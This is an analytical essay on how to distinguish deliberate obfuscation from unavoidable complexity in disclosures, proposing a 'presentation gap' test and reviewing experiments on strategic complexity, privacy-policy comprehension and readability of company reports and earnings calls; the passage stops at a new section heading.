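# Telling obfuscation from irreducible complexity: could the sender cheaply have said it more simply?

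## The test and the choices it leaves open

Obfuscation means giving out information in a form that makes it hard to use. An obfuscated message can be entirely true. For example, a bank may print all of its fees and still leave customers unable to work out what an account will cost them. Such messages are difficult to forbid, or even to count, because an honest message about a complex subject can also be hard to follow.

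Two accurate letters can each take an ordinary reader forty minutes, even though only one of them could easily have been simpler. In the first, a water company explains how it will calculate household bills from January, but the rates are spread over four pages, among news about reservoirs and repeated thanks to loyal customers. With an hour and a half of extra work, the company could have written a table and a sample bill that a householder would understand in twelve minutes. In the second, a hospital tells a patient how to adjust a blood-thinning drug before an operation, depending on kidney function, the kind of operation and six other medicines. The hospital's staff tried several shorter drafts, but every one either left out a case or took patients longer. Reading time and fact-checking can't distinguish these letters, because the difference is whether the sender could have written a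 clearer one with little extra work.

Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, start from evidence that company managers sometimes use complexity to obfuscate and sometimes to inform. In the persuasion model in *When competence hurts* (2017), a message's clarity depends on the sender's effort, the complexity of the matter and the reader's competence, so an unclear message need not mean bad news.

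The sender is the person, firm or AI system that makes the disclosure. The receiver is the reader or checker it is meant for, who has limited time and skill. A presentation is one way of putting a given content into words, data or code. Its extraction effort is the time or computation that a stated receiver needs to get the content out of it.

In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, Herbert Simon had already distinguished the information in a representation from the work of using it. Two representations are informationally equivalent if each can be rebuilt from the other without loss. They are computationally equivalent if the same information can be extracted from each with about the same amount of computation. His example is a rectangle twice as long as it is high, with one line cutting it into two squares and another running from corner to corner. To find out whether the lines cross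 inside the rectangle, someone who has the facts as sentences, plus the axioms of geometry, must prove a theorem. Someone who has the coordinates of the points must solve two simultaneous equations, while someone who has a drawing can see the answer by looking at it.

Now write D(m) for the receiver's extraction cost for a message m. Write A(b) for the set of presentations of the same content that the sender could have made at an extra cost of at most b, with what it knew at the time. The presentation gap is

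gap(m) = D(m) − min { D(m′) : m′ ∈ A(b) }

and m counts as obfuscating when the gap exceeds a threshold. The message m itself belongs to A(b), since it costs nothing extra, so the gap never falls below zero. A larger budget can only add presentations to the set, so the gap can only grow with b. The threshold is there because almost any text would get slightly easier with another hour's work, and without a threshold almost everybody obfuscates. Irreducible complexity is the difficulty that remains in every presentation of the content, for a stated receiver and language. The formula has no term for what the sender meant to do; whether it needs one is a separate question.

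No field uses this formula as its standard definition. It combines proposals that people in economics, law and computer science made separately.

The economic account comes closest to this test. *A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) describes a shopper who needs time τ + t to learn a firm's price. The first part, τ, is unavoidable, like driving to the store or loading a web page. The firm chooses the second part, t, by hiding its shipping charges or telling its salespeople to talk for a while before giving the price. If the firm could have set t to zero within its budget, the presentation gap is exactly t. In one version of the model, shoppers don't know τ. Similarly, a homeowner who spends an afternoon getting a quote from a contractor sees only the total time, so she may conclude that all quotes take that long and not ask a second contractor.

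Ellison and Wolitzky let obfuscation be either costly or free for the firm, and they treat clarity as free. The law professor Wagner (2020), in *Incomprehensibility and the Law*, argues that clarity takes effort. She describes a "comprehension asymmetry", in which the speaker is better able than the audience to make sense of the information but does not bother to, and she would make that speaker responsible for being clear. But she grants that well-meaning speakers skip the work too, because communicating clearly takes more time than it is worth to them. This is the reason for the budget b. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, call some truthful reports "unnecessarily complex", which implies that the sender could have made a simpler report.

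Computer scientists use a similar comparison for the opposite purpose. A program obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves identically but nobody can make sense of the code. In *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, Goldwasser and Rothblum call the result best-possible if anything an efficient reader can learn from it could also be extracted efficiently from any program of similar size that computes the same function. They too fix the content, limit the alternatives and compare them, but they want the presentation that reveals the least. They also have an advantage over anyone who judges letters, because "the same function" has an exact meaning, which is the same output for every input.

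### One letter and four choices

The water company's letter shows how much the formula leaves to whoever applies it. Suppose the company had these versions within reach, with all times in minutes:

| Version | Extra writing | Reading, householder | Reading, accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter as sent | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| The letter without news and repetition | 20 | 30 | 7 |
| A table of charges with a sample bill | 90 | 12 | 6 |
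| A one-line formula in symbols | 10 | 55 | 2 |
| The table, redesigned after trials on readers | 2,400 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the receiver is a householder with no training in accounts, and the content is everything that determines what any household will pay. Suppose also that the budget is two hours and the threshold is fifteen minutes. An employee had proposed the table in October, so nobody needed to search for the idea, and the table is the easiest version within budget. The gap between the letter and the table is 40 − 12 = 28 minutes, which exceeds the threshold, so the letter fails.

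The result of the test depends on what counts as the same content. The company's lawyers may argue that the statutory terms are part of the letter's content, because "occupier" in the statute covers people whom "the person who lives there" does not. If so, the table no longer qualifies as an alternative, because it uses plain words, and neither does the formula. The trimmed letter is then the best alternative, the gap shrinks to ten minutes, and the original letter passes.

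That answer can be an excuse, but it can also be right. Ken Adams, who writes manuals on drafting contracts, critiques an experiment that compared legalese with simpler versions in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*. He suspects that the experiment's extracts avoided phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless", which cause many contract disputes. He concedes that if the extracts had included them, the two versions would arguably have differed in meaning as well as clarity.

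Automatic checking does not always stop a simplifier from changing a text's meaning. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplifier tuned at Google with an automatic checker, which broke each original into single claims, looked for each claim in the rewrite and scored eight kinds of error. The finished system still changed an "increasingly recognized" lung disease into one "becoming more common", which is a different claim because doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it.

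A standard of sameness can also be too strict, as an experiment on privacy policies shows. In *Cognitive Economic Curves*, Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025) paid 300 people to accept or reject the policies of hypothetical apps. Each policy came with a list of five "red flags", practices to avoid, and participants were rewarded for accepting it if it contained no more than two of them. The researchers varied whether the wording was succinct or long-winded and whether the policy included ten extra, irrelevant items. The extra items lowered accuracy more than the long-winded wording did. Yet if "content" means every statement in the policy, deleting those items changes the content, and a sender could defend any message by adding true facts to it. The content therefore has to be what the receiver needs for some stated decision. That is still hard to determine when receivers need different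 things. The experimenters drew new red flags for each trial, so an item that was irrelevant in one trial could be a red flag in another, and a real company writes one policy for customers with many different concerns.

The result depends on **which receiver** the test uses. If an accountant replaces the householder and everything else stays the same, she reads the letter in eight minutes and the one-line formula in two. The gap is now six minutes, so the same letter passes. Henry Smith's *Community and Custom in Property* (2009) makes a related point about legal customs, that the more information a custom demands of people, the more common knowledge its audience must already have. Wagner's first step in reforming a disclosure rule is to name the target audience.

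But experts can also benefit from simpler wording. Gizmodo reported that lawyers scored 45 percent on average when recalling documents in legalese, against 38 percent for nonlawyers, and that the lawyers scored above 50 percent with a simplified version. Readers with similar backgrounds can also differ a lot. In the privacy experiment, 62.3 percent of participants did better with succinct, uncluttered policies than with long-winded, cluttered ones. Many of the others did better with the long-winded, cluttered policies, no doubt partly because of sampling noise. A verdict about "the reader" therefore applies to an average reader, or to whichever reader the judge has picked.

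Even for one reader, D(m) combines a lot in a single number. *Clear Disclosures* (Bucher, Caplin and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides from the year before, compares only disclosures with the same information. It ranks one as clearer only if its readers accept at least as often whenever accepting would leave them better off, and at most as often whenever it would leave them worse off. If each disclosure does better on a different one of these conditions, neither is clearer. The later experiment found something similar, in that irrelevant items made people turn down good policies, while long-winded wording made them accept bad ones.

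Time spent is also an unreliable measure of D, because readers may give up quickly on a difficult document. The policies with both defects led to the worst decisions and the lowest estimated effort, perhaps because people stopped engaging with walls of text. Extraction cost therefore has to mean the effort needed to get the content out at a stated level of success.

The result depends on how much extra writing time the test allows. With thirty minutes instead of two hours, the company could trim the letter but not draw up the table, so the gap would be ten minutes and the letter would pass. With forty hours, it could test the table on readers, and the gap would rise to 34 minutes.

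Smith's theory of property, according to *Property and Information* (2025), centres on the premise that information takes effort from both speaker and audience. This suggests drawing the line by weighing the sender's effort against the readers'. If ten thousand households read the letter, ninety minutes of writing would save them about 4,700 hours in total, which makes a two-hour limit look arbitrary. A limit that grows with the number of readers seems easier to defend, though it would require far more of a water company than of a landlord with three tenants.

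Technology also changes how much work it takes to simplify a text. According to *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, people answered 82.2 percent of questions correctly after reading ChatGPT's versions of medical documents and 62.2 percent after reading the originals. A hospital that once needed half an hour of a doctor's time to write a plain version may now need only a few minutes to check one. A report that could have passed the test ten years ago could therefore fail it today.

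**What "available" means.** Suppose no employee ever proposed the table. On the strictest reading, a presentation is available if somebody with perfect insight could write it down within the budget, so the table still counts and the letter still fails. On a middle reading, the sender must be able to find the presentation, and the time spent searching counts against the budget. If the company's writer would have spent an hour on layouts that did not work, the table takes 150 minutes instead of 90, and the letter passes. On the most lenient reading, the sender must already have known of the easier version, so the letter again passes.

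The definition of A(b) above follows the middle reading, since it depends on what the sender could have produced with what it knew. If a simpler version only had to exist, a sender could be blamed for missing one that nobody could have found. Requiring that the sender actually knew of one would let senders avoid blame by never looking, and not looking is common. Contract lawyers rely on old templates, and legalese survives mainly through convenience and tradition, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. Adams thinks some lawyers may never have considered that they could write a contract differently.

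### Why the easiest version may not be the shortest

The formula is the shortest entry in the table, at one line, and the hardest for the householder. A short text saves space by leaving things for the reader to supply. This helps her if she can supply them at once, but if she has to look up symbols and work out an example herself, the writer has only shifted the work to her. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, describe information that is only implicit in a string of sentences, so that a reader has to compute it before using it, "sometimes at great cost".

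The lung-disease text shows this with real readers. The original has 90 words and the simplified version has 115, mostly because the rewrite explains its terms. It says that emphysema "damages the air sacs in the lungs" and that fibrosis is scarring. The share of correct answers to the question about what happens to patients' lungs rose by 38 percentage points, the largest gain for any question in the study by Guidroz and colleagues, who had screened out people with a background in the subject. Across all topics the gain was only 3.9 points, from 44.3 to 48.2 percent, so a text that looks easier does not necessarily take much less effort to understand.

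Cutting words helps when they add no information, as the succinct privacy policies showed. But rules that judge difficulty only by a text's surface features fail. The Flesch reading ease score, which some American states use to regulate insurance policies, is based on the length of words and sentences. In the privacy experiment, the score reflected the long-winded wording but not the ten irrelevant items, because it doesn't account for the text's total length. Total length is no better a guide, as the formula shows, and for data there is also no general method for finding the shortest description.

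An early form of the idea treats brevity and clarity as separate demands. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) argued that people interpret each other on the assumption that speakers cooperate, and he spelled out cooperation as a list of maxims. The maxims of manner concern how a speaker says something: avoid obscurity, avoid ambiguity, be brief, be orderly. Grice explained brevity as avoiding "unnecessary prolixity", and a hearer can judge what is unnecessary only by thinking of what else the speaker could have said. The maxims often conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes. For example, a water company that sent the bare formula would obey "be brief" but break "avoid obscurity".

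Grice also saw that obscurity depends on the receiver. In one of his examples, an adult speaks obscurely in front of a child so that another adult will understand but the child won't.

Grice's best-known case of long-windedness is a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of "Home Sweet Home". The reader notices that the reviewer passed over the shorter word "sang", and concludes that something was badly wrong with the singing. Since "sang" would not have conveyed this, the two versions differ in content, and the reviewer has obfuscated nothing. He broke the maxim openly and expected the reader to notice. Grice distinguishes this from the case of a speaker who breaks a maxim "quietly and unostentatiously" and is then liable to mislead.

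The reviewer's trick works because everybody knows the word "sang". The householder with the water company's letter has no simpler version to compare it with. She has never seen the table and does not know that an employee proposed it in October, so after forty minutes she may reasonably decide that water charges are a difficult subject.

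## A laboratory game in which the simple report is free

Unlike that householder, the receivers in an experiment by Jin and colleagues always knew that the sender could have sent something simpler. The researchers wanted a setting in which complexity could come only from the sender's choice.

In each round, a computer paired participants at random, made one the sender and the other the receiver, and drew a secret number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. Only the sender saw it. The sender could not lie about the number, but chose how long the report would be, from 1 to 20. At length 1, the receiver simply saw the secret number. At greater lengths, the computer made up a table of that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to it. A sender with a 2 who chose length 20 might have sent this:

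7, −4, 9, −10, 3, −6, 8, 1, −2, −9, 5, 10, −7, 4, −3, 6, −8, 2, −5, 1

The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without a calculator or scratch paper. If she ran out of time, the computer entered a random guess for her. For a secret number b and a guess a, the payoffs were

receiver: 110 − 20 × |(b − a)/2|^1.4

sender: 110 − 20 × |(10 − a)/2|^1.4

The receiver wanted to guess the secret number correctly, and the sender wanted her to guess as high as possible, whatever the number was. If the number was 2 and she guessed 2, she earned 110 units and the sender lost 29. If she guessed 5, she earned 75 and the sender earned 38. One dollar was worth 150 units.

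The main sessions had 294 participants, all aged 25 or younger. Each played 30 rounds and took both roles. After every round, both players saw the secret number, the report length, the guess and their own payoff.

In theory, hardly anyone should send a long table. Suppose that senders with a 1, a 2 or a 3 all do. A receiver who knows this never guesses above 3 and sometimes guesses lower, so a sender with a 3 does better to show it plainly. Once the 3s stop sending tables, the 2s have the same reason to stop. Economists call this unravelling. In the end, only senders with a 1 might still send tables, so a receiver who sees a table should guess 1 without adding anything up.

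The participants did not play this way. Senders used more than five numbers in 57 percent of rounds and at least fifteen in 38 percent. When the secret number was 1, 73 percent of senders chose at least fifteen numbers, compared with 39 percent when it was 5 and 9 percent when it was 10. The median guess was correct for every secret number, but the average guess was 1.18 too high for a 1, 0.94 too high for a 2, and 0.40 too low for a 10.

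Some of this is mechanical, because a wrong guess about a 1 can only be too high. Any confusion therefore helps a sender with a 1 and hurts a sender with a 10. When a receiver runs out of time, the computer guesses at random, which also helps senders with low numbers. This happened to nearly a tenth of the receivers who got twenty numbers, and leaving out those rounds lowers the average overestimate for twenty-number reports from 0.66 to 0.48.

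Jin and colleagues compare what senders earned with what they would have earned under unravelling, measuring both from the lowest possible payoff. Senders with a 2 gained 71 percent and senders with a 3 gained 16 percent, while senders with a 10 lost 4 percent. The gain for a 2 was only about 18 units, or twelve cents, a round.

About 15 percent of senders with a 1 passed up the gain by using five numbers or fewer. Receivers may have rewarded them for it, since the average guess in those rounds was 1.6. Guessing 2 instead of 1 cost a receiver 8 units and gave the sender 25.

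Senders kept obfuscating as they gained experience. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the average report on a 1 grew from 14.5 numbers to 16.0, while the average report on a 10 shrank from 5.8 to 2.5. Receivers improved only somewhat, with their average error on long reports falling from 1.27 to 1.00. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, where senders could stay silent, repeated feedback did move play towards unravelling. A receiver can add up a long table wrongly and believe the result, which can't happen when the sender is silent.

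### Naive or overconfident receivers

Receivers might not realise that senders use long tables to hide low numbers, or they might realise it but be overconfident about their own addition. Suppose a receiver hurriedly adds up a long table and gets 7. In reports of fifteen numbers or more, the secret number was 7 only about one time in twenty, and it was 3 or less 56 percent of the time. She should therefore doubt her sum and consider a lower guess.

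Let F(b) be how often the secret number is b when the report is long, and G(e) how often a receiver's sum is off by e. A receiver who gets the sum x should give each b a probability proportional to F(b) × G(x − b). A naive receiver assumes that F is flat, meaning every number is equally likely. An overconfident receiver overestimates the accuracy of her sums, so she treats G as more concentrated at zero than it is. Both mistakes pull a receiver's guess towards x, so it is hard to tell from guesses alone which one she is making.

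To estimate G, the researchers paid 160 participants to add up twenty numbers in a separate test, where nobody gained by misleading them. They predicted how receivers with different beliefs would guess about long reports, allowing for a small share of random guesses. The table shows the average guess minus the truth, excluding receivers who ran out of time.

| | Secret number 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
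| Actual guesses | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Correct beliefs about F and G | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| 12.6 percent of receivers naive | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| All receivers naive | +0.87 | +0.09 | −0.82 |
| Overconfident receivers | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |

Addition errors, some random guessing and the floor at 1 explain nearly all of the overestimate for low numbers in the first column. The evidence for a psychological bias comes from the other columns, where receivers trusted high sums more than they should have.

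The model can rule out fully correct beliefs and a small naive minority as the whole explanation, but it does little to distinguish universal naivety from overconfidence. In Jin and colleagues' October 2018 version, the prediction with all receivers naive fits almost as well as the one with overconfidence (average log-likelihoods of −1.294 and −1.272, against −1.553 for correct beliefs).

Participants' answers to questions after the last round help distinguish between them. Participants estimated that the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers was 2.5. It was actually 3.6, and in the game they had guessed 4.2. They were more suspicious of long reports than the facts warranted, but their guesses in the game did not reflect that suspicion. Only 12.6 percent overestimated the average, which is the share shown in the table. By contrast, 34 percent overestimated how many answers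 they had got right in the addition test.

The 2018 version concluded that receivers understood the senders' strategy and were overconfident. The published abstract says only that the mistakes "could be driven by" naivety about that strategy or by overconfidence. This caution seems right, because participants were not paid for accurate answers about their beliefs, and people may not play according to the beliefs they state afterwards. In a further test, the researchers ruled out naivety by telling 70 participants how often each number really occurred. When the number was 1, these participants still overestimated it by 0.95 on average, compared with 1.33 in the game. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small, and ordinary arithmetic mistakes would also produce such errors.

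### The presentation gap in one round

The game fixes almost every choice that made the water company's letter hard to judge. The content is one whole number, and every table conveys it exactly. The receiver has one stated decision to make and the same tools as everyone else in the room. A short report costs the sender no more than a long one, so a larger budget would not give the sender any more presentations to choose from. The sender also picks the length from a list that includes 1, so the strict, middle and lenient readings of "available" give the same answer.

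Take the sender with a 2 who chose twenty numbers. Receivers who answered in time needed 42.8 seconds on average for a twenty-number report and 9.2 seconds for a single number. The presentation gap is therefore 42.8 − 9.2 = 33.6 seconds. Other lengths give smaller gaps:

| Report length | Average time (seconds) | Gap (seconds) | Average error | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.4% |
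| 5 | 18.2 | 9.0 | 0.18 | 0% |
| 10 | 28.8 | 19.6 | 0.44 | 1.9% |
| 15 | 36.6 | 27.4 | 0.71 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 42.8 | 33.6 | 1.01 | 9.8% |

These times understate the gap for long reports. They exclude receivers who never finished, and those who did finish made larger errors than receivers who read a single number. Receivers would need even more time to get twenty numbers right as often as they get one number right.

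Even in this game, the threshold has to be chosen. If it is fifteen seconds, a report of ten numbers counts as obfuscating and a report of five does not. The gap also doesn't depend on whether the sender profited. A sender who hid a 10 in twenty numbers, perhaps out of confusion or spite, produced the same 33.6 seconds and probably lost money by it.

### Measuring the difficulty of real formats

Seconds are a reasonable measure for sums, but privacy policies need a better one, partly because people give up on reading them. In October 2024, Eric Spurlino of the US Federal Trade Commission presented what Bucher and colleagues call an experimental "wind tunnel" for disclosure formats. The team had Claude 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, read the privacy policies of popular websites and write a program that turned twenty yes-or-no facts about an app into a policy. One format conveyed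 the facts in about 1,300 words. The other, which the model designed to be as readable as possible, conveyed the same facts in about 250.

Participants saw one of the two formats and accepted or rejected a policy in each of 30 rounds, with stakes that varied. The researchers plotted how often people accepted a policy against how much accepting it was worth to them. A clearer format gives a steeper curve. The method goes back to nineteenth-century experiments in which people judged which of two weights was heavier.

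The team's 2025 experiment, the one with red flags and irrelevant items, also used the stakes to put a price on reading. If people decide better when more is at stake, then care must cost them something, or they would have taken it anyway. Half of the policies in the experiment were good, so someone who rejected everything would be right half the time. Write A(t) for the share of correct decisions at stake t. At a stake of d, the benefit after subtracting the effort of reading is

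N(d) = ∫₀ᵈ (A(t) − ½) dt

and the cost of reading is K(d) = d × (A(d) − ½) − N(d).

In an invented example, accuracy rises steadily from 60 percent when nothing is at stake to 70 percent at a stake of 0.5, where accepting a policy raises or lowers the chance of a prize by 50 percentage points. At that stake, accuracy is 0.2 above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the reader's decisions add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the chance of winning compared with rejecting everything. Average accuracy across the stakes is 0.15 above guessing, so N is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The cost of reading is the difference between the two, equivalent to 2.5 percentage points of the chance of winning. A perfect reader with no costs would reach 0.25, so the format's comprehensibility score is 0.075 / 0.25, or 30 percent. In the real data, Bucher and colleagues put the cost of reading at around one percent of the value of the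 eight-dollar prize.

The calculation assumes that people weigh effort against reward sensibly. It estimates the effort they made, which can be much less than full understanding would take. If someone ignores the text whatever the stakes, their accuracy stays the same and the calculation puts their reading effort at zero. N is therefore a safer guide to clarity than K.

Higher stakes reduced wrongful rejections, but did much less to stop people from accepting bad policies, the error that long-winded wording makes more common. So a regulator can't assume that people will read well enough to overcome bad wording when a decision is important.

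This method could give a better D for the presentation gap. But it compares only formats that somebody has already written, so it can't show whether a sender could have found an easier one.

### Follow-ups, and what the game leaves out

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication of the number game. The closest experiment is de Clippel and Rozen's from 2020, which Jin and colleagues describe. Senders could make receivers count blue and red balls in a display, and a majority again obfuscated.

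*Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity* (Qu, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines a game with several receivers, who can analyse an extra disclosure but also want to match what the others do. In the laboratory, wanting to match others made capable players less likely to analyse the disclosure, especially when they believed that others would not understand it. People might therefore leave a disclosure unused even when they could easily analyse it.

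Readers outside a laboratory may also ignore a simple version. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed people one of six versions of the same privacy policy before asking about risky sexual behaviour, and simplifying the policy did not help, according to Public Citizen's *Ben-Shahar & Chilton Study Finds Simplifying Privacy Disclosures Doesn’t Help*. Participants in the number game earned money for getting the content right, but people taking a survey can skip the notice with no immediate loss.

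Jin and colleagues deliberately excluded disclosure costs, legal worries and senders who don't know the truth. They also matched players anonymously, so no sender could gain a reputation for clarity. They leave open whether overconfidence matters in the same way for difficult language, where a reader has no sum to check.

The receivers' knowledge of the rules probably matters most. They knew that the sender of a long table could have sent a simple one, and many still guessed too high. Householders usually lack that knowledge, so the game may understate how well obfuscation works outside the laboratory. But long company reports sometimes contain extra information, as Aghamolla and Smith note, whereas long reports in the game never did. An investor who treated every long report as bad news would therefore sometimes be wrong.

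## Company reports and earnings calls

Participants in the number game could always name the simpler report, because it was the secret number itself. Investors see only the annual report that a company filed. To find out whether it was harder to read than necessary, researchers have to estimate how hard it would have been if the managers had tried to be clear. Most compare the text with something else, such as other companies' reports or the way outsiders talk about the same company.

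### Hard reports and low profits

Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, asked whether companies with poor results file reports that are harder to read. Li's 2006 draft covers 55,719 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2004. A program removed headings and tables from each report and scored the remaining text in two ways. One was length. The other was the Fog index, Robert Gunning's estimate of how many years of schooling a person needs to understand a text on one reading:

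Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A score of 12 to 14 is ideal, and 18 or more means unreadable.

Companies with lower earnings filed longer reports with higher Fog, and when a company's earnings fell, its next report tended to be harder to read. The effect was small, as Li had half expected. An annual report also contains the accounts, so a manager gains little by hiding this year's result in long sentences, and more by hiding what will happen next year. Among profitable companies, those with harder reports were less able to sustain their profits in later years, an effect Li considered large. Li concluded that managers "may be opportunistically choosing the readability of annual reports" to hide bad news.

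Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, considered other explanations for the same results, including that bad news may simply take more explaining. Suppose a chain of shops has a good year and writes, "Sales rose 8 percent, as we planned." This sentence has a Fog score of 2.8. Another chain has a bad year and writes, "Sales fell 8 percent because a flood in our Ohio warehouse delayed the delivery of orders that customers had placed for the holidays." That scores 16.2. The second chain could have lowered its score to 7.6 by writing, "Sales fell 8 percent. A flood hit our Ohio warehouse. It delayed holiday orders."

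The two chains' original sentences are 13.4 points apart. Better writing could have removed 8.6 of those points, while the other 4.8 come from having a flood to report. Comparing companies, as Li did, gives only the total gap of 13.4 points.

Li also found that profits were less likely to last at companies whose managers used more words like "because" when discussing their results. Managers might write that way to disguise a one-off gain or to explain honestly where it came from.

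The Fog index is also a poor measure of difficulty in this field. Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, criticise its use on financial texts and propose defining readability as the effective communication of information relevant to valuing a company. The index counts "company" and "operations" as hard words, though investors have no trouble with them.

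A further problem is that researchers usually delete the numbers from a text before scoring its readability. Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, counted them instead. They started with Wall Street Journal articles that were not mainly about company earnings, where no manager had a reason to hide anything. Articles with more numbers used simpler words, even at the level of single sentences. The same was true of the section of company reports in which managers discuss their results. There, the quantity of numbers largely explained the link between readability and profit.

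So profitable companies may just quote more figures, and figures tend to come in plain sentences. Managers could still be responsible, since those with bad results might avoid quoting them, and Siano and Wysocki leave that possibility open. But reports with and without the figures differ in content, so they can't be compared as versions of one message.

### Splitting a manager's speech in two

Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate the two causes of difficulty. They studied earnings calls, the quarterly telephone conferences in which a company's managers present its results and then take questions from analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Arnold (2018), in a digest of the same title, gives the sample as 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011.

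The analysts on an earnings call provide a benchmark for how complex the managers' language needs to be. They are discussing the same company on the same day, and they have little reason to obscure anything because they want information from the managers. If the analysts also use long sentences and technical words, the business probably requires such language.

The researchers began by calculating the Fog index separately for the managers' presentation, the managers' answers and the analysts' questions. They then ran a regression, which finds the formula that best predicts managers' Fog across all the calls:

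managers' Fog = a constant + b × analysts' Fog + the effects of business complexity + a remainder

Bushee and colleagues use twelve measures as proxies for business complexity, including the company's size, debt, research spending, recent acquisitions, swings in cash flow and restructuring costs. They call the predicted part of a manager's Fog "information" and the remainder "obfuscation".

Suppose the formula predicts a Fog score of 16.1 for a chief executive's presentation, and the actual score is 19. The information part is 16.1 and the obfuscation part is the remaining 2.9, equivalent to about seven extra words per sentence. If the presentation had scored 15, the obfuscation part would have been −1.1.

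A second regression relates the two parts to information asymmetry, meaning that some investors know more than others. The researchers measured it by illiquidity, or how far a given amount of trading moves the share price. When investors suspect that others know more than they do, they trade more cautiously, so small trades move the price further.

Earlier studies had found that complex language as a whole was associated with more information asymmetry. Bushee and colleagues found that the information part was associated with less asymmetry and the obfuscation part with more. According to Arnold, the obfuscation part lowered liquidity by up to 12 percent at median values. Arnold also notes that the complex language of poorly performing companies generally mixed information and obfuscation, so a hard-to-read report from a struggling company is not necessarily a cover-up.

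Bushee and Huang (2019), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, applied the same split to later calls, from 2006 to 2016, and asked what each part predicted. Their main tests use 29,664 calls. The table also includes the 2018 result on information asymmetry.

| | When the information part is larger | When the obfuscation part is larger |
|---|---|---|
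| Information asymmetry | Lower | Higher |
| Earnings growth in the next year | Higher | Lower |
| Analysts' forecasts after the call | Go up | Go down |
| Share returns in the three days around the call | No clear relation | Lower |
| Share returns over the following quarter | Higher | No clear relation |

Much of this disappears without the split. Analysts' forecasts showed only a weak relation to the overall Fog of managers' presentations and none to the Fog of their answers. Bushee and Huang also report the result on earnings growth in the version they published in 2024.

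However, Bushee and colleagues measure obfuscation only relative to what is normal for a company of that kind, whereas the presentation gap compares a message with the easiest version available. The remainders in a regression like this one average zero by construction, so some managers always have positive remainders and others negative ones. If every manager added five useless words to every sentence, the regression's constant would rise and nobody's obfuscation part would change. The method can therefore rank managers, but it can't show how much obfuscation there is in total.

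### Whether analysts are a fair benchmark

Analysts may pick up the managers' way of talking. If a manager spends twenty minutes on "synergistic optimisation initiatives", analysts will probably use the phrase in their questions. This raises the analysts' Fog, so the formula predicts a higher Fog for the manager and counts some of the padding as information. In the extreme case, if padding were the only thing that varied between calls and analysts' questions always picked up half of it, the regression would predict managers' Fog perfectly and count all of the padding as information.

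Bushee and Huang accept that managers influence the benchmark, and they interpret it accordingly. They assume that managers who want to inform will engage with analysts, which encourages complex questions, and that managers who want to reveal little won't engage and will get simpler ones. They cite a study in which calls with more engagement were more informative. On this view, the information part partly reflects how much complicated material the manager chose to share. That makes it a doubtful measure of irreducible complexity, which depends only on the content and the receiver.

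*Financial statement comparability and managers linguistic choices in conference calls* (2023) includes analysts' Fog from the previous period in its regression. This removes the most direct kind of copying, because a manager's speech on one call can't influence questions asked on an earlier one. But a manager who has always talked the same way also influenced the earlier questions.

The same paper also offers some support for the split. Managers should have less left to explain when their company's accounts are easy to compare with competitors' accounts, and these managers did use simpler language. The difference was in the information part, and the obfuscation part was not significantly related to how comparable the accounts were.

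Managers may also know things that analysts don't, and need different words to explain them. Suppose a drug company's head of research has just learned that a trial failed in one group of patients and has to explain why. The analysts haven't heard of the problem, so they ask about sales. None of the twelve business measures records a failed trial either. Her explanation therefore goes into the remainder, which the researchers would call obfuscation.

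Complex language with other innocent causes can also be mistaken for obfuscation. Brochet, Naranjo and Yu (2012), in *Causes and consequences of linguistic complexity in non-U.S. firm conference calls*, found that companies from countries with a greater language barrier use more complex language in their English calls. Warren Buffett, whom Aghamolla and Smith quote, suggested that the writer of an incomprehensible filing may not understand the subject. In their main tests, Bushee and Huang compare each company with itself over time, which controls for lasting traits such as a manager's accent or wordiness, but not for events such as a failed trial.

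The obfuscation part predicts lower earnings growth, which is consistent with managers hiding bad news but doesn't prove it. The failed trial also predicts lower growth, however clearly the head of research explains it. It could even raise information asymmetry for a while, since specialists would understand the explanation first. Bloomfield's objection therefore applies to the obfuscation part as well as to the raw Fog index.

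Better evidence comes from companies whose managers might have manipulated the accounts, such as those whose earnings had just matched or narrowly beaten the previous year's. At these companies, the obfuscation part was more strongly linked to lower growth. This favours obfuscation as the explanation, because these managers had more to hide, though manipulated accounts may also be harder to explain.

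Analysts are experts, so their language shows what an expert needs, but ordinary investors seem to need something else. In Bushee and Huang's data, share prices reacted immediately to the obfuscation part of the complexity, but to the information part only after the call, when analysts had published their reports. Investors apparently couldn't recognize useful complexity from the speech alone.

Simplifying for ordinary investors can disadvantage others. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025), in *Information Flow and Market Efficiency*, found that managers used less jargon in earnings calls after the US Plain Writing Act, and that this reduction was associated with a less efficient market, one in which prices reflect the available information less well. This is only an association, but jargon is often precise. A manager who replaces "impairment" with "loss" makes the sentence easier but no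 longer says what kind of loss it was.

### Managers who polish good news

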